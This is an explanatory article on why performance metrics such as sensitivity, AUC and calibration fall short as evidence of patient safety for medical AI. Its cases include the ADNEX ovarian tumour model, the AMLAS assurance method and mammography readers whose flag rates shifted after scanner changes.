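# Performance metrics as evidence that a medical AI component is safe, for patients overall and in subgroups

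## What performance metrics measure and what a safety argument must show

Medical AI is software trained on past patients' data to carry out a clinical task on new patients, such as picking out suspicious mammograms or estimating who on a ward will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Before the software reaches a clinic, its makers usually run it on cases that already have a reference answer, such as a biopsy result, and count how often its outputs match. Performance metrics are numbers calculated from these counts that summarise how well the outputs match the reference answers on that set of cases. Good metrics appear in regulatory files, journal articles and sales material, where readers can easily mistake them for proof that the product is safe.

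Whether a patient comes to harm depends on the whole clinical system: the patients, staff, equipment, information and procedures through which a hospital or clinic gives care. The AI model and its immediate software (the component) are only one part of that system. A metric describes the component alone, on the cases its makers happened to test. Getting from the metric to a conclusion about patient safety therefore takes an argument, which needs concepts from both medical statistics and safety engineering.

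### One table of results

The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between an advanced cancer operation and a more conservative one. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) applied 32 metrics to ADNEX's results for 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

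Because ADNEX produces a probability and the surgeon needs a decision, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score at or above which the output counts as a flag. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, the results were these:

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (risk of 10% or more) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives | 578 |
| Not flagged (risk below 10%) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives | 316 |
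| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Both take the true diagnosis as given, but nobody knows it when the decision is made. A surgeon seeing a flagged patient wants the positive predictive value (PPV) instead, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Here it is 414 of 578, or 72%.

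That 72% depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the whole group that has the condition, which was 49% among these women. Suppose a general clinic uses the same model at the same threshold on 1,000 women, of whom 50 have cancer, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The model flags about 48 of the 50 women with cancer and about 339 of the 950 with benign tumours. The PPV drops to 12%, so about seven in eight flags are false alarms.

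When a disease is rare, developers often add extra diseased cases to the test set, which makes prevalence higher there than in the clinic. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), note in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* that this does not change sensitivity or specificity as long as prevalence is the only difference. If the clinic's tumours are also smaller or of other types than those in the test set, sensitivity may fall.

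The threshold is a medical choice. Choosing 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a patient with cancer. When ADNEX's developers consulted clinicians in several countries, the answers ranged from 5%, which allows up to 19 unnecessary operations per cancer, to 40%, which allows up to three for every two cancers. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, therefore argue that the threshold is not part of the model. They cite heart disease prevention, where one set of American guidelines lowered the accepted risk threshold in 2013 and a later set raised it again. Sensitivity and specificity change whenever the threshold does, so neither figure means much unless it is reported with its threshold.

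### Ranking and calibration

The metric that developers quote most often, the AUC, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. It also equals the chance that a random person with the condition scores higher than a random person without it. The 434 malignant and 460 benign cases make 199,640 such pairs, and ADNEX ranked about 91% of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.91. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

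An AUC carries no information about the threshold a hospital will use. Van Calster and colleagues show this by dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The AUC stays the same because the order of the women has not changed, but no woman can reach the 10% threshold, so every cancer goes unflagged. The AUC also does not reflect prevalence, so it would be the same in the general clinic where seven flags in eight are false. Nor does it account for the difference in harm between a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation. Against critics, Van Calster and colleagues say the AUC is not misleading, because it measures ranking well, but they also hold that no AUC is high enough on its own to label a model useful.

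The division by 100 destroys calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. Among women whom a well-calibrated model puts at 20% risk, about 20 in 100 have cancer. ADNEX was not well calibrated. Its predicted risks added up to about 353 cancers among the 894 women, but 434 had cancer.

When the researchers corrected the probabilities, the ranking did not move and the AUC stayed at 0.911. At the same 10% threshold, though, sensitivity rose from 95% to 98% and specificity fell from 64% to 42%. In patients, that is 7 missed cancers where there had been 20, and 269 false alarms where there had been 164. Overall accuracy, the share of all women classified correctly, dropped from 79% to 69%, so a developer who watched accuracy would have thrown the correction away. On the terms that the threshold itself sets, the correction was a small improvement: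 13 more cancers found for 105 more false alarms is about eight per cancer, just inside the accepted nine. (Net benefit, a metric with that exchange rate built in, rose by a hair.)

One change to the model moved three metrics in different directions and left a fourth unchanged. Which of them matters depends on what happens to a woman in the clinical system after a false negative and after a false positive, which the table doesn't show.

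### From a wrong output to a harmed patient

Harm means injury to a patient's health, bodily or psychological, including injury from treatment the patient did not need. A hazard is a state of the clinical system that could lead to such harm. A wrong output from a model is neither of these yet. If ADNEX gives a 4% risk to a woman with a malignant tumour and the surgeon overrules it, nothing further follows. The hazard arises when the hospital has booked her for an operation too limited for her cancer. Between the error and the injury lie several steps, and at each one people or procedures can stop the error or help it along. In outline, for this model:

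| Step | What can stop the error | What can make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty measurements enter the model | A check for missing or implausible values | A scanner of a type absent from the test data |
| The model gives a low risk to a woman with cancer | A rule that sends unusual cases to a specialist | A threshold borrowed from a different kind of clinic |
| The team reads the result as "low risk" | A specialist who judges the scan before seeing the score | Staff who trust the score over their own reading |
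| The hospital books conservative surgery (the hazard) | A case meeting that reviews each booking | A full schedule with no time for review |
| The operation leaves cancer untreated (the harm) | Early follow-up, which can limit the damage | Follow-up that relies on the same low-risk label |

Makers of medical AI often count on a clinician to catch its mistakes. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI tool's marks and once without. Some of the marks falsely indicated an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The least experienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the tool, but only 7 of 30 when it showed them false marks. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. Nine readers is a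 small sample, but the contrast suggests that the same component could be tolerable in one department and hazardous in another, depending on how experienced the readers are.

A correct diagnosis does not always protect the patient either. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee doctors read breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of them wrong. When the trainees chose the correct diagnostic category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate in 19.4% of cases. A test that scored only their diagnoses would not have detected these changes in management.

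A strong component also does not reliably improve the performance of the people who use it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinicians working with AI, reports a randomised trial in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%. This was one trial on written cases, with a model now several generations old, and the gap may well differ for current models. Still, the model's score in this trial was a poor guide to how well doctors performed with it. According to Petrick and colleagues, the FDA distinguishes standalone testing of the model from reader studies, which measure how users perform with it, and generally requires reader studies when a user has to interpret the output.

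Even measurements taken after a model has entered use can mislead if they only track prediction. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model may keep good discrimination (its ability to rank patients) and good calibration while making outcomes worse. For example, if a model predicts a poor outcome for certain patients, doctors may withhold a treatment that might have helped them. The patients then do badly, as predicted, and the model scores well.

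### Requirements and the safety case

Unlike most model evaluations, safety engineering starts with a hazard and works out the conditions that the system and its components must meet to keep the hazard's risk acceptable. These conditions are called safety requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which describes a method from the University of York, tells developers to write each requirement without mentioning any metric, then translate it into something they can test. It explains that risk and safety generally can't be measured directly from a model, so developers have to use a metric as a substitute, and someone must justify that substitution.

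For ADNEX, the first version might be that the component must not give a low-risk result to women with malignant tumours more often than experienced examiners do now. The testable version might set, as illustrative figures, a sensitivity of at least 95% and a specificity of at least 60% at the 10% threshold, both before and after menopause and on each make of scanner in use. Hawkins and colleagues list several sources for the acceptable level, including the performance of the existing system, established standards, and the judgement of clinicians and other stakeholders. The level also depends on the rest of the pathway. It may be lower where an independent clinician examines every case, provided the clinician's check works in practice.

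Van Calster and colleagues object to rules such as "we need at least 90% sensitivity", because they can force very different thresholds, and very different numbers of false alarms, depending on specificity and prevalence. Such a rule is empty on its own, since a model that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%. The cancer-screening example in the AMLAS guidance partly meets the objection by limiting both kinds of error within a described clinical setting. It does not settle how many unnecessary operations are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer. Developers cannot derive that trade-off from test data, and a requirement that does not state it still implies one.

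Percentages also leave out the severity of individual errors. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that misreads a 40 mph sign. Reading it as 70 is much more dangerous than reading it as 30, but a plain error count treats the two mistakes as equal. The 20 cancers that ADNEX missed likewise count equally in the table, whether they were slow-growing or aggressive.

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In England, makers of health software are already expected to produce one, under a standard that NHS England published in 2018 and put out for consultation in 2026. In a safety case for ADNEX, the 95% sensitivity would support the claim that the component seldom assigns a low risk to a woman with cancer. The case would also need evidence that the test patients resemble the hospital's own,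 that staff use the 10% threshold, that someone reviews unusual cases, and that surgeons do not defer to a score they have reason to doubt. If any of these conditions fails, the conclusion about safety may not follow, even though the sensitivity figure is still correct.

### An average and the patients inside it

A metric can concern the right hazard and still fail as evidence of safety for some of the people exposed to that hazard. For example, a group of 100 patients with a disease might include 90 with the usual form and 10 with a rare form.

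| | Patients | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual form | 90 | 86 | 4 | 96% |
| Rare form | 10 | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The overall sensitivity of 90% is correct, but it is a weighted average in which the usual form counts nine times as much as the rare one, so it is close to the result for the usual form. Patients with the rare form make up a tenth of the total but account for six of the ten misses. The average could still be 90% if the model found all 90 patients with the usual form and none of the 10 with the rare form. It could also rise while results for the rare form got worse. An update that found 89 patients with the usual form and 2 with the rare form would raise overall sensitivity to 91% but halve it for the rare form.

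Overall sensitivity also depends on the mix of patients who have the disease, even if it does not depend on how common the disease is. At a specialist hospital where half the patients have the rare form, the model's overall sensitivity falls to 68%, although it handles each form as before.

The rare form is one example of a subgroup, a set of patients who share a feature such as a form of disease, age, ethnicity, or the machine used to examine them. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came mostly from men (93.6%). If women also made up 6.4% of the cases in a test set, a model that missed every case in women would lose at most 6.4 percentage points of overall sensitivity.

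The obvious remedy is to split the results by subgroup, but this requires enough patients in each subgroup and a record of who belongs to which. If a component finds 4 of the 10 cases in a subgroup, its true sensitivity there could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. If nobody has recorded who belongs to a subgroup, good performance on the group as a whole can mask poor performance on that subgroup, which researchers call hidden stratification.

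If the rare form also looks harmless to doctors, their check fails for the same patients as the model does and adds little protection. A safety case that multiplied the model's average error rate by the doctors' would then badly understate the danger to these ten people.

Any metric offered as evidence of safety must therefore relate to a named hazard, and its value must hold for each kind of patient exposed to that hazard.

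## Two manufacturers that judged safety by performance metrics

Engineers at the University of York wrote AMLAS for machine learning in any industry, from cars to aircraft. To see whether it would suit medicine, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, compared each of its six stages with what two manufacturers of medical AI already did. The researchers came from NHS Digital, which then ran national IT systems for England's health service, the University of York, and two companies in the field. Both manufacturers had many metrics, but neither had explicitly derived them from safety requirements for the wider clinical system.

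One manufacturer, a breast screening company, makes a model that reads mammograms and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to call the woman back for more tests. Two people currently read every mammogram, and the company wants its model to replace the second. Mia, a model that clinicians in Scotland have evaluated, does the same kind of work. The other manufacturer, an admissions company, makes a model that identifies the patients at greatest risk of needing unplanned care. The company's own staff then coach those patients in managing their health, to try to prevent emergencies.

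The researchers held three one-hour online workshops with each company separately. The lead researcher had written questions for every stage of AMLAS, typically quoting a point from the guidance and asking whether the company agreed with it. Participants answered some questions after the workshops because they had to consult colleagues.

### From a hazard to a number

Safety engineers and clinicians must first establish the hazards and safety requirements of the whole clinical system. AMLAS then applies those requirements to the component in six stages. The table shows the stages for a component that reads mammograms, with illustrative figures.

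| Stage | What it produces | For a mammogram reader |
|---|---|---|
| Before AMLAS | Hazards of the clinical system, and system safety requirements | Hazard: the service sends a woman with cancer home until her next screening, three years later. Requirement: in women with very dense breasts, the two readings together miss no more than 12 cancers in 100, as two human readers do now |
| 1. Scoping | The component's share of those requirements, with no metric yet | The component must catch enough of the cancers that the first reader misses |
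| 2. Model requirements | Measurable levels of performance and robustness | In women with very dense breasts, it flags at least 60% of the cancers that the first reader misses, on every make of X-ray machine in use |
| 3. Data | Data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Mammograms from those machines, with enough cancers in very dense breasts |
| 4. Learning | Candidate models, and a log of the reasons for choosing one | A decision threshold that reaches 60% without too many false alarms |
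| 5. Verification | Independent tests on data that the developers have not seen | Hard cases, such as cancers that caused symptoms between screenings |
| 6. Deployment | Tests inside the clinical system, and plans for wrong outputs | A trial period in which the component reads alongside both human readers and affects nobody's care |

The 60% depends on how many cancers the first reader misses and how the service uses the component. Suppose that the first reader, a radiologist, misses 30 of every 100 cancers in very dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a white tumour. Suppose also that the component is the second reader, and that the service calls back any woman whom either reader flags. To reduce the misses from 30 to 12, the component must flag 18 of the 30, or 60%. In practice, a third reader may settle disagreements, and can wrongly dismiss a correct flag. The component also needs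 a limit on false alarms.

An ordinary sensitivity figure isn't enough to tell whether the component meets this requirement. A component that flags 80 of the 100 cancers in this group has 80% sensitivity, however much its misses overlap with the radiologist's 30. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, the component flags 24 of those 30 cancers and the pathway misses 6. But both may miss the same faint tumours. In the worst case, all 20 of the component's misses are among the radiologist's 30, so it flags only 10 of those 30 and the pathway misses 20.

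Testing the more specific metric takes a lot of data. A company needs about 100 cancers in very dense breasts to get 30 that the first reader missed. If one screened woman in ten has very dense breasts and 8 in 1,000 of those women have cancer, that means screening about 125,000 women. The component would then have to flag at least 24 of the 30 missed cancers for a 95% confidence interval to lie entirely above 60%. Archives of known cancers would shorten the work if they record what the first reader decided.

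The reference answers matter too. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after researchers changed how three specialists settled the correct answer, from a majority vote to a joint decision. Developers usually can't collect complete data. In the guidance's road-sign example, 43 signs under various combinations of weather, time of day and obstruction make 16,856 cases. Patients vary in more ways than road signs do, so developers have to justify the gaps in their data.

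Each stage also has an argument pattern, a diagram with blanks that developers fill in for their own product. The top claim is that the component meets its allocated safety requirements in a defined environment. It is supported by narrower claims about data, learning, verification and deployment, which are in turn supported by evidence such as test results. At the verification stage, developers need more than a passing score. They must also justify their choice of test data and show that they kept verification independent of development.

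The pattern assumes that the earlier study of the clinical system identified the right requirements. Evidence for that belongs in the safety case for the whole system. If the hazard analysis had overlooked women with very dense breasts, every claim about the component could be true and those women would still be unprotected. The York group has since turned to this wider argument in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which starts from the whole system.

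### What the two companies measured

At every site where it installed its model, the screening company assessed sensitivity, specificity, the recall rate (the share of screened women called back for more tests) and the cancer detection rate (the share found to have cancer through screening). The model was not run on images it could not read. The admissions company required an AUC above 0.80 and no false negatives linked to extreme events such as death. It also wanted the model to perform equally well across different patient attributes. It used other sources to fill gaps in patients' data.

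Both companies judged the component's safety by its yes-or-no output and the effect of that output on the pathway. Laher and colleagues found that, in practice, this mostly meant relying on metrics. If a manufacturer was satisfied with the figures, it treated the component's contribution to the wider system as safe. The review's central finding is that metrics can compromise the safety of the wider system when they are not specific enough to their context. For example, different types of patient may need their own metrics.

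The screening company's site-by-site checks are useful because a model can do well on one hospital's machines and badly on another's. They do not replace checks by type of patient, because a hospital's average can hide poor performance on women with very dense breasts just as easily as a national average can.

The admissions company's rule about extreme events comes closest to a requirement derived from a hazard, since it starts from something that happens to a patient. But the rule is weaker numerically than it looks, because even if the test data included 50 patients who died and the model flagged all of them, its true miss rate could be as high as about 6%. Neither the rule nor the AUC target limits false alarms. Their number depends on the decision threshold, which determines which patients the coaches contact and presumably reflects how many they have time for.

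The review reports no subgroup results and no injuries from either product, so its warning is based on how the companies reasoned. Both companies took care over safety. The screening company, for example, was writing a safety case under DCB0129, the English standard for makers of health software, and had told hospitals to complete DCB0160, the companion standard for organisations that use such software. It froze its model before deployment, and a multidisciplinary team had to approve any change that affected the system's safety requirements. But neither company had an explicit chain of reasoning from a hazard to each metric.

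Some of the reasons were practical. The admissions company said that its engineers want to deploy models and could see safety as extra work. It also said that finding additional data for independent verification was "tricky".

Two companies and six hours of workshops are thin evidence about an industry. Company employees co-wrote the paper with Ibrahim Habli, who also co-wrote AMLAS, so this was not an independent trial of the method. The University of York later summed up the project by saying that AMLAS aligns closely with actual practice. That is generous, given that neither company explicitly did the central work of the first two stages.

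### When a more accurate component is a safer one

The screening company defended its reliance on metrics by telling the researchers that, for its product, "if the model is more accurate with its binary decision it is safer". It conceded that overall safety also depends on how hospitals deploy the model and on the workflow around it. A new version does make women safer if it misses fewer cancers in every group of women, raises no more false alarms and changes nothing else about the service, but accuracy can rise even when these conditions aren't met.

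Accuracy counts every correct answer equally, and almost all screened women are healthy. Suppose 10,000 women attend and 80 have cancer:

| | Earlier version | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers, of 80 | 8 | 16 |
| False alarms, of 9,920 healthy women | 992 | 694 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 92.9% |

The update is more accurate but misses twice as many cancers. A model that flagged nobody would be 99.2% accurate. The correction to ADNEX had the opposite effect, finding more cancers but lowering accuracy. The screening company avoided this problem by tracking sensitivity and specificity separately.

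Even a real gain in sensitivity makes no difference to patients if the pathway would have found the extra cancers anyway. Suppose an update raises the AI reader's sensitivity in very dense breasts from 80% to 85%, so that it detects five more of every 100 cancers, but the radiologist had already flagged all five. The pathway still misses as many cancers as before. The gain also has to occur in each subgroup, not only on average.

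Staff also have to keep working as they did before. A radiologist who learns that the second reader rarely misses anything may look less carefully, and the pathway could then lose some of the component's benefit. AMLAS tells developers to allow for automation bias when they allocate requirements. However, *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* criticises approaches of this kind for not fully addressing how clinicians and AI interact to reach a diagnosis.

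The comparison with human readers is also less reliable than it sounds. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) point out that developers often use human performance as the gold standard, although it varies between clinicians and over time for the same clinician. A model that beats the average radiologist may therefore still perform worse than the radiologist it replaces.

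The conditions about subgroups and shared misses are probably the most likely to fail, because unusual tumours are scarce in training data and are often hard for radiologists too. The company's claim is most likely to hold for a small update to an AI reader already in use, when tests at the same sites and on the same patient groups show that no group does worse.

### What the NHS told manufacturers

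The review recommended extra guidance for medicine, and NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* was in place by February 2023. It explains, under the heading "High performance ≠ to safe performance", that models can do very well on the typical form of a condition, but many conditions also have lesser-known variants, and a high score is unlikely to be accurate for these if the data contain too few of them. Under the guidance, manufacturers should therefore use metrics that together cover different patients and types of condition, and include extreme and unforeseen cases in their data.

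Manufacturers should also justify each metric for the specific clinical use, including the balance between sensitivity and specificity. The admissions company made a similar suggestion in the workshops, that developers should write down the consequences of optimising a given metric. For instance, reducing false negatives raises sensitivity but tends to lower the PPV.

This advice is sound but hard to enforce. The guidance sets no minimum number of rare cases and no acceptable level of performance on them. It ties many of its recommendations to a particular document or step in AMLAS, where an assessor could look for them, but it lists the warning about high performance and the advice on choosing metrics only as a "General consideration".

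Manufacturers can't easily check a company's own archive for bias either. NHS Digital warns against assuming that past data from the hospital or clinic where the model will be used are unbiased. Equipment, staff and patient populations all change, and these changes affect the records. A screening archive, however large, also omits women who never come for screening.

The guidance also covers "soft constraints", desirable properties such as trust and explainability that manufacturers may have to judge largely by qualitative criteria. Explainability concerns whether people can understand why a model gave a particular output. Hawkins and colleagues count a soft constraint as a safety requirement only if it has a clear link to a safety outcome. They describe one way to test explainability, using a DeepMind system for eye disease that maps the retina before giving a diagnosis. Clinicians look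 at the map without the diagnosis, and the testers see whether the clinicians can interpret it.

A good explanation can reveal that a model relies on a clinically irrelevant feature, which a high AUC could conceal. After a case study on taking patients off mechanical ventilation, Jia and colleagues concluded that explanation methods are valuable evidence for a safety case but do not assure safety by themselves. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes building explainability into the NHS's existing safety process, on the grounds that DCB0129 and DCB0160 were written for software that always gives the same output for the same input. Laher and colleagues add that manufacturers may have to accept somewhat lower performance to make their models explainable.

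### The 2025 account of AMLAS

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) published the first full journal account of the method in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. They separate claims about a component's safety from claims about its performance, and say that a single threshold can rarely represent safe operation. They work through a numerical example of a car that must stop at stop signs.

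Developers start from the number of stop signs a careful human driver would miss in 1,000 miles. They then estimate how many signs the car will pass over that distance and how many camera frames it will capture of each. From these figures they derive a requirement that the component correctly detect a sign in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of it. Two more requirements limit false detections to under 1% per frame and position errors to 1.2 metres. A hospital could set a requirement for an AI mammogram reader in much the same way, starting from the number of cancers its human readers miss.

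The paper then combines all three requirements into one metric, mean average precision, with a minimum of 0.90, which fits poorly with its own warning. Two detectors can reach the same score with different mixtures of missed signs and false detections, so the score alone cannot show that a car is safe. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers must later show that the component meets each of the three original requirements.

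The paper also mentions medical applications, including a sepsis treatment adviser whose developers defined safety requirements in terms of unsafe treatments. It focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and mostly leaves out large language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to models that learn by trial and reward.

*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, by Jia, Verrill and colleagues, describes an AI system that helps pathologists diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, the team found a hazard that nobody had identified at the design stage. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the cancerous tissue on its map, so a pathologist who relied on the map might underestimate the extent of the disease. A test of sensitivity would still count this sample as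 a success. The team had to revise its original hazard analysis, which AMLAS assumes is complete before stage 1. The paper argues that regulatory approval may not be enough, because new hazards can arise from how a hospital uses a system.

Hospitals can look for such hazards before they rely on a component. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes a phased trial of Paige Prostate at three NHS sites. The trial included 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them involving AI. In the first phase, pathologists worked without the AI. In the next two, they made their own diagnosis and locked their report before seeing the AI's output, then recorded and resolved any disagreement before signing off the case. The researchers could therefore see what the AI added to each diagnosis while the pathologist's independent reading still protected the patient.

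Paterson and colleagues recommend two kinds of monitoring after deployment. The first checks whether the component meets its requirements as it runs, so that staff can switch to an alternative when it doesn't. The second checks whether the requirements still suit the hospital, and it revealed the problem with the tissue map. They consider it an open question how developers can define precise metrics for safety requirements.

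## A breast screening reader in Scotland and Sweden's screening trial

The screening company in the NHS review wanted its model to replace the second person who reads each mammogram. Clinicians in north-east Scotland have tested a product built for that job, first on past mammograms and then in a working clinic. Researchers in Sweden have since followed about 106,000 women in a trial to test whether a similar product changes how many cancers are diagnosed after a normal result.

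The product tested in Scotland is Mia, made by the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies. It reads the four X-ray images of a standard mammogram and scores them from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspicious images. Flagging a mammogram counts as an opinion that the service should recall the woman. In 2023, researchers from the University of Aberdeen and NHS Grampian, the region's health service, published a test of version 2 on 55,916 screening mammograms from 2016 to 2019. Two people had read each mammogram, and a third had decided when they disagreed.

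### A good AUC and an unusable threshold

Mia's AUC in Grampian was 0.95. At the preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia flagged 26,671 of the 55,916 screens (47.7%) for recall. The screening service had recalled 5.0%.

These figures are compatible because, as the ADNEX example showed, the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one kind of scanner adds 0.1 to every score, so that a typical healthy woman's score rises from 0.05 to 0.15 and that of a typical woman with cancer rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The order and the AUC stay the same, but the healthy woman's score is now above the threshold.

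Mia flagged 438 of the 450 cancers that screening had found, a sensitivity of 97.3%, so sensitivity alone would not have revealed the problem either. Its specificity was only 52.7%, and because fewer than one screen in 100 had a cancer, its PPV was 1.6%, or about 61 flags for each cancer it caught.

Preset thresholds had worked well for Mia elsewhere. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) covers 275,900 past cases and reports a specificity of 89% to 90% for version 2.0 at three English centres, each using a different manufacturer's scanners. One of the manufacturers was Hologic, which also made Grampian's scanners, but Kheiron had not evaluated Mia on Grampian's model, the Selenia Dimensions. The good result on another Hologic model evidently did not carry over to it.

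### The scanner upgrade

The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 of the screens so that it could set a local threshold. When they applied the new threshold month by month, they saw Mia's recall rate jump on four of the five scanners, at a different date on each. Nobody had changed Mia, but the image files showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the scanner's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

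Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade and from 23.8% to 38.6% afterwards, roughly a threefold increase. The first human reader's recall rate barely changed, and their sensitivity and specificity improved slightly. The hospital's ordinary checks on its readers would therefore not have revealed the change in Mia's behaviour.

Kheiron then set two thresholds, 0.2712 for the old scanner software and 0.4319 for the new. On the 45,444 screens not used for this recalibration, Mia's recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0% and its sensitivity from 98.3% to 91.4%. Mia flagged 21 fewer of the 303 women with cancer and gave about 16,000 fewer false alarms.

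The test was much less informative about each scanner. On one, Mia flagged 26 of 31 cancers, so its true sensitivity there could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 94%. On the mobile unit it flagged all five, but its true sensitivity there could plausibly be as low as 48%. The researchers found no significant difference in sensitivity between scanners, but said these comparisons were too small to rely on.

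Other products have had the same problem. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of a Google AI reader on data from 2016, then ran it at 12 London screening sites in 2023 without letting it affect anyone's care. The AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new data. Yet in roughly the first two weeks the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After the team reset the thresholds, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. In the old data, the AI also recalled 10.9% of women examined on the Selenia Dimensions, the type of scanner used in Grampian, but only 6.3% of those examined on an older Hologic machine.

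In these cases the model produced too many flags. A shift towards too few is more dangerous because people are less likely to notice it. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found such a shift in Switzerland. They ran a commercial product, ProFound AI, on 22,673 past mammograms from three makes of scanner, first with a single threshold and then with a separate threshold for each make.

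| Scanner | Flagged, shared threshold | Screen-detected cancers missed | Flagged, own threshold | Screen-detected cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 12.9% | 4 of 62 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 17.2% | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 8.4% | 8 of 33 |

The Philips scanner took a quarter of the mammograms but accounted for 12 of the 16 cancers missed with the shared threshold. The product gave Philips images much lower scores, and an executive at the company said it had been trained mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Using separate thresholds for different scanners caught four of those 12 cancers. Blum and colleagues chose and tested each threshold on the same mammograms, so the real improvement may be smaller. They suggest that some clinics may have to stop using AI on certain scanners.

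### The price of an extra cancer

After recalibration, the researchers in Grampian compared Mia with the first human reader on the same 45,444 screens.

| | Mia | First human reader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged, of 303 | 277 | 261 | 16 |
| Recall opinions | 5,896 | 2,446 | 3,450 |
| False recall opinions | 5,619 | 2,185 | 3,434 |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 86.1% | 5.3 points |
| PPV | 4.7% | 10.7% | −6.0 points |

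Each extra cancer detected came with about 215 extra false recall opinions (3,434 divided by 16). The difference in sensitivity behind those 16 extra cancers could have arisen by chance (p = 0.067).

This would be a poor trade-off if every recall opinion led to a recall, because a 13.0% recall rate is well above the UK limit of 9% and a recalled woman faces further tests, sometimes a biopsy, and days of worry. In double reading, however, when Mia flags a woman and the first reader does not, her images go to arbitration, where a more senior reader or a panel looks again and decides. Most of the 215 would therefore take up an arbitrator's time without leading to a recall. How many women would be recalled depends on the arbitrators, and the table has no information about them.

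Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, measured the effect of arbitration. They took past mammograms from two London centres, replaced the second reader's opinion with that of Google's model, and asked 22 readers to arbitrate wherever the centre's rules required it. Before arbitration, when a flag from either reader counted, specificity with the AI was 88.2%. The arbitrators removed nearly three-quarters of the false alarms, which raised specificity to 96.8%, slightly higher than the 96.5% for two human readers.

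The drawback was that more cases went to arbitration. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the number more than doubled, from 891 to 2,158. Even so, the researchers estimate that total reading time there would fall by 36%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary read.

### Cancers that appear after a normal result

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a normal screen and the next one. Their number is the most direct measure of how often a screening service sends women with cancer home. Some of these cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, some were hidden in dense tissue, and others had barely begun to grow.

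The Grampian test set contained 138 interval cancers, and recalibrated Mia flagged 47 of them (34.1%). This looks like a large gain, because the human readers had recalled none of these women for those cancers. But the researchers defined a flag as correct only if screening had found the cancer, so all 47 flags count as mistakes in the specificity of 87.6% and the 5,619 false opinions. If sensitivity covered interval cancers as well as those found at screening, Mia's would be 324 of 441 (73%) instead of 91%.

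Some of the 47 flags were probably luck, since a model that flagged 13% of women at random would flag about 18 of the 138. Clinicians who reviewed the old images could see no lesion in 56 cases. Mia had flagged 15 of those, compared with about 7 expected from random flagging. It also flagged all three cancers that the clinicians judged clearly visible and missed, which are the ones a second reader most obviously ought to catch.

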